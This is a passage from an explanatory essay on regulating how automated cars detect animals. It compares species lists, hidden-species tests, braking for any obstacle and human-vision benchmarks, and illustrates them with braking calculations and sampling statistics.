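The ostrich is a useful test case because its shape is unfamiliar but it always keeps a foot on the ground when walking. If the car detected the ostrich and not the kangaroo, the kangaroo's hop would be more likely than its shape to explain the failure. The galloping moose shows that the problem extends to local species, since a test can include moose and still leave out how they move when frightened.

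The camel counts against the argument. It is about as tall as a moose and also has long legs and a heavy body, so a car's ability to detect moose is decent evidence that it would detect camels. Handel and colleagues relied on a similar resemblance when they tested their moose detector on a horse with a rider.

Misclassifying the horse and rider may do little harm. Suppose the software mistakes the pair, who together are 2.4 m tall, for one pedestrian 1.7 m tall. If it estimates distance from apparent size, it would place them at 28 m when they are 40 m away, and the car would brake early.

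The argument also applies to tests with people, since braking for a few pedestrian dummies doesn't prove that a car will brake for every person. Regulators accept such tests because people are fairly similar in shape and gait, so success with a few dummies is reasonable evidence about other people. Animals vary far more, so a test with a few species is weaker evidence about the rest, especially those that least resemble the ones tested. A test with moose, for example, is weaker evidence about kangaroos than about camels.

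In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most everyday concepts have an "open texture", meaning that however carefully we define a word, an unforeseen case may turn up that the definition doesn't settle. One of his examples was a creature that looks like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. Open texture is a reason to expect disputes about any rule on animals, perhaps over a carcass or a robot dog. But it doesn't explain why detectors miss kangaroos, because everyone agrees that a kangaroo is an animal. The detector has learned something narrower than the word "animal" means, so redrafting the rule wouldn't help.

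### Adding species market by market

A carmaker could test whether its cars detect the main animals in each country where the cars are sold. This is fairly practical because a few species account for most animal collisions, such as kangaroos in Australia, and roe deer and moose in Sweden. The European Commission's rules for automated vehicles are a step towards this because they require manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence such as accident data. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) also wants authorities to check vehicles on real roads in the other countries that an approval covers.

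One objection is that lists based on past accidents are always out of date. Saffary and colleagues warn that purely data-driven models of driving hazards may leave out those that could happen but haven't yet. Carmakers also have less reason to collect data for small markets. Volvo sent a team to film kangaroos, but a carmaker that sells a few hundred cars a year where cassowaries live is unlikely to do the same for them.

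A species name also isn't specific enough for a test, as the galloping moose shows. Ten species, each with four kinds of movement, three viewpoints and two levels of light, already make 240 combinations. Simulation could cover many of them cheaply, if someone checks a sample against real animals. A short list of species still seems well worth having where one animal dominates, as the kangaroo does in Australia, though it can't show much about other animals.

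### Using one broad animal class

A rule could require cars to detect any animal above a minimum size, which would exclude insects. The right minimum depends on the rule's purpose. The rule can ignore cats if it is meant only to protect people in the car, but it should cover them if it is also meant to protect the animals, as Sentient Futures would like.

A more serious problem is that a broad word in a rule, like a broad label in a data set, doesn't ensure that a detector will recognize species it wasn't trained on. A regulator could test for this by choosing species after the carmaker had finished the software and checking that they weren't in the training data. The test would still use a list of species, but no carmaker could tune a system to it.

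The number of species tested limits what such a test can show. If the examiner draws ten at random from all the species that matter and the detector reliably finds every one, we can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about a quarter of all those species. A detector that could find only 74% of them would still have about a 5% chance of passing. With 30 species tested, the limit falls from about a quarter to about a tenth.

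The examiner should also set a minimum recall for each species, not just an average. The pictures would be hard to find, since few people have filmed 30 kinds of animal crossing roads in front of cars. Each species could also be used only once or twice before carmakers learned of it and added it to their training data. Still, a test with hidden species deals with the argument above more directly than a published list could, because it measures how well the detector handles animals that nobody tuned it for.

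### Braking for any solid obstacle

A car could also brake for anything solid in its path without identifying it. The European Commission's rules already require automated vehicles to avoid foreseeable collisions with obstacles that appear suddenly, such as debris and lost loads. A kangaroo in the lane is arguably an obstacle too. Braking for any solid object would have helped with any kangaroo that Volvo's radar registered but its camera didn't recognise.

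A requirement without a list is difficult to write because braking hard is itself dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² while another follows one second behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that car hits the first at about 34 km/h. Risking such a collision may be acceptable to avoid a moose, but not to avoid a rabbit or an empty cardboard box.

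The death rates from Maine, 0.37% of collisions with moose and 0.02% with deer, give a rough idea of how much size matters. If one hard stop in 100,000 causes a death behind the car, and braking always prevents the collision ahead, then counting only deaths, braking hard for a moose is worthwhile when the chance of hitting it is more than about 0.3%. For a deer, the chance has to be more than 5%. Collisions with rabbits kill almost nobody, so on this measure braking hard for one is never worthwhile. The figure for hard stops is made up, but changing it would change both thresholds in proportion.

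The car doesn't need to know the species to apply different thresholds. Software can calculate an object's height from its size in the image and its distance, as measured by radar or lidar. But height is an imperfect guide to weight, since a tumbleweed can be as tall as a sheep. Magnusson gave a similar reason for Volvo's decision to identify objects before braking.

How an animal is likely to move also matters. Suppose a kangaroo standing 5 m from the edge of the lane starts hopping towards it when a car travelling at 100 km/h is 50 m away. The kangaroo moves at 25 km/h. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the kangaroo moves can just stop in time. A car that waits until the kangaroo is in its lane brakes 0.7 seconds later and reaches the kangaroo's path at about 61 km/h.

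Software can react to movement without identifying the animal, but the best time to slow down is before the animal moves. A roadside post and a standing kangaroo are both solid objects beside the lane, but only the kangaroo is likely to jump into it. Without some kind of classification, the car has to slow down for both or for neither.

A reasonable compromise is to slow gently for anything uncertain and save hard braking for large objects that are in the car's path or clearly heading for it. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 70 m, and hard braking can then stop the car in another 31 m. The car would therefore need to detect the object about 100 m away, a distance at which the cassowary detector missed many birds. Passengers in an automated taxi might tolerate slowing for the occasional post, but a driver using an assistance system may get annoyed and switch it off.

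Of the four approaches, this one relies least on a list of species. A regulator could specify the object's height, weight and speed, and test with dummies whose shapes vary at random. But the car could still misjudge the distance to an animal that hops.

### Requiring the car to see what a person can see

A person who has never seen a kangaroo would still brake for one, so human sight might seem a better standard than any list. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a requirement that a computer can check. Under this requirement, a change to a picture that doesn't affect people's decisions about it shouldn't affect the software's decisions either.

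Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online, showed them pictures for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether each contained a car. Software had altered some of the pictures in one of eight ways, such as blurring them or adding frost. The researchers measured the visible change on a scale from 0 to 1 and found the point at which people's answers became significantly worse, which was 0.84 for frost. To meet the requirement, a system has to be at least as accurate on pictures altered up to that point as on the originals. Under a second version, it has to keep giving the same answers, which engineers can check without labelling any pictures.

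None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50, a widely used network, was right on 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of those with added noise. The tests also revealed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had not. One network ranked first of seven on a standard test with compressed pictures, but fifth on their accuracy requirement.

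For kangaroos, the main weakness is that both requirements compare the system with itself. In one of Hu and colleagues' worked examples, a network satisfies the accuracy requirement by getting a third of the original pictures and a third of the altered ones right. A detector that missed every kangaroo in perfect light would satisfy it too, because frost couldn't make the result worse. A detector that always mistook kangaroos for tree stumps would meet the requirement for consistent answers.

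A regulator could fix this by comparing the system with people. Researchers could record ordinary drives in a region, show short clips to volunteers, and ask whether they would slow down for anything. The car's software would then have to find the same things. Nobody would need to list species, since the test would include whatever animals happened to be on the road. The clips would still come from one region, so researchers would have to repeat the test elsewhere. Hu and colleagues' thresholds are similarly limited to pictures of the same kind, for instance from the same geographic area and a similar camera. With a set of low-resolution pictures, the threshold for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

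Video clips would also include movement, which Hu and colleagues left out because they altered single pictures. A volunteer watching a kangaroo hop would know that it wasn't really moving away from the car, and the software's distance estimates would have to show the same.

But human sight is a low standard at night. In most of Sweden's fatal moose collisions, the driver apparently never braked. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN draft uses a broader comparison, with a "competent and careful human driver". Such a driver might slow down at dusk on a road with moose warning signs, even without seeing a moose. But a thermal camera can detect a warm animal beyond the headlights' reach, and a requirement based only on what people can see wouldn't oblige a carmaker to fit one.
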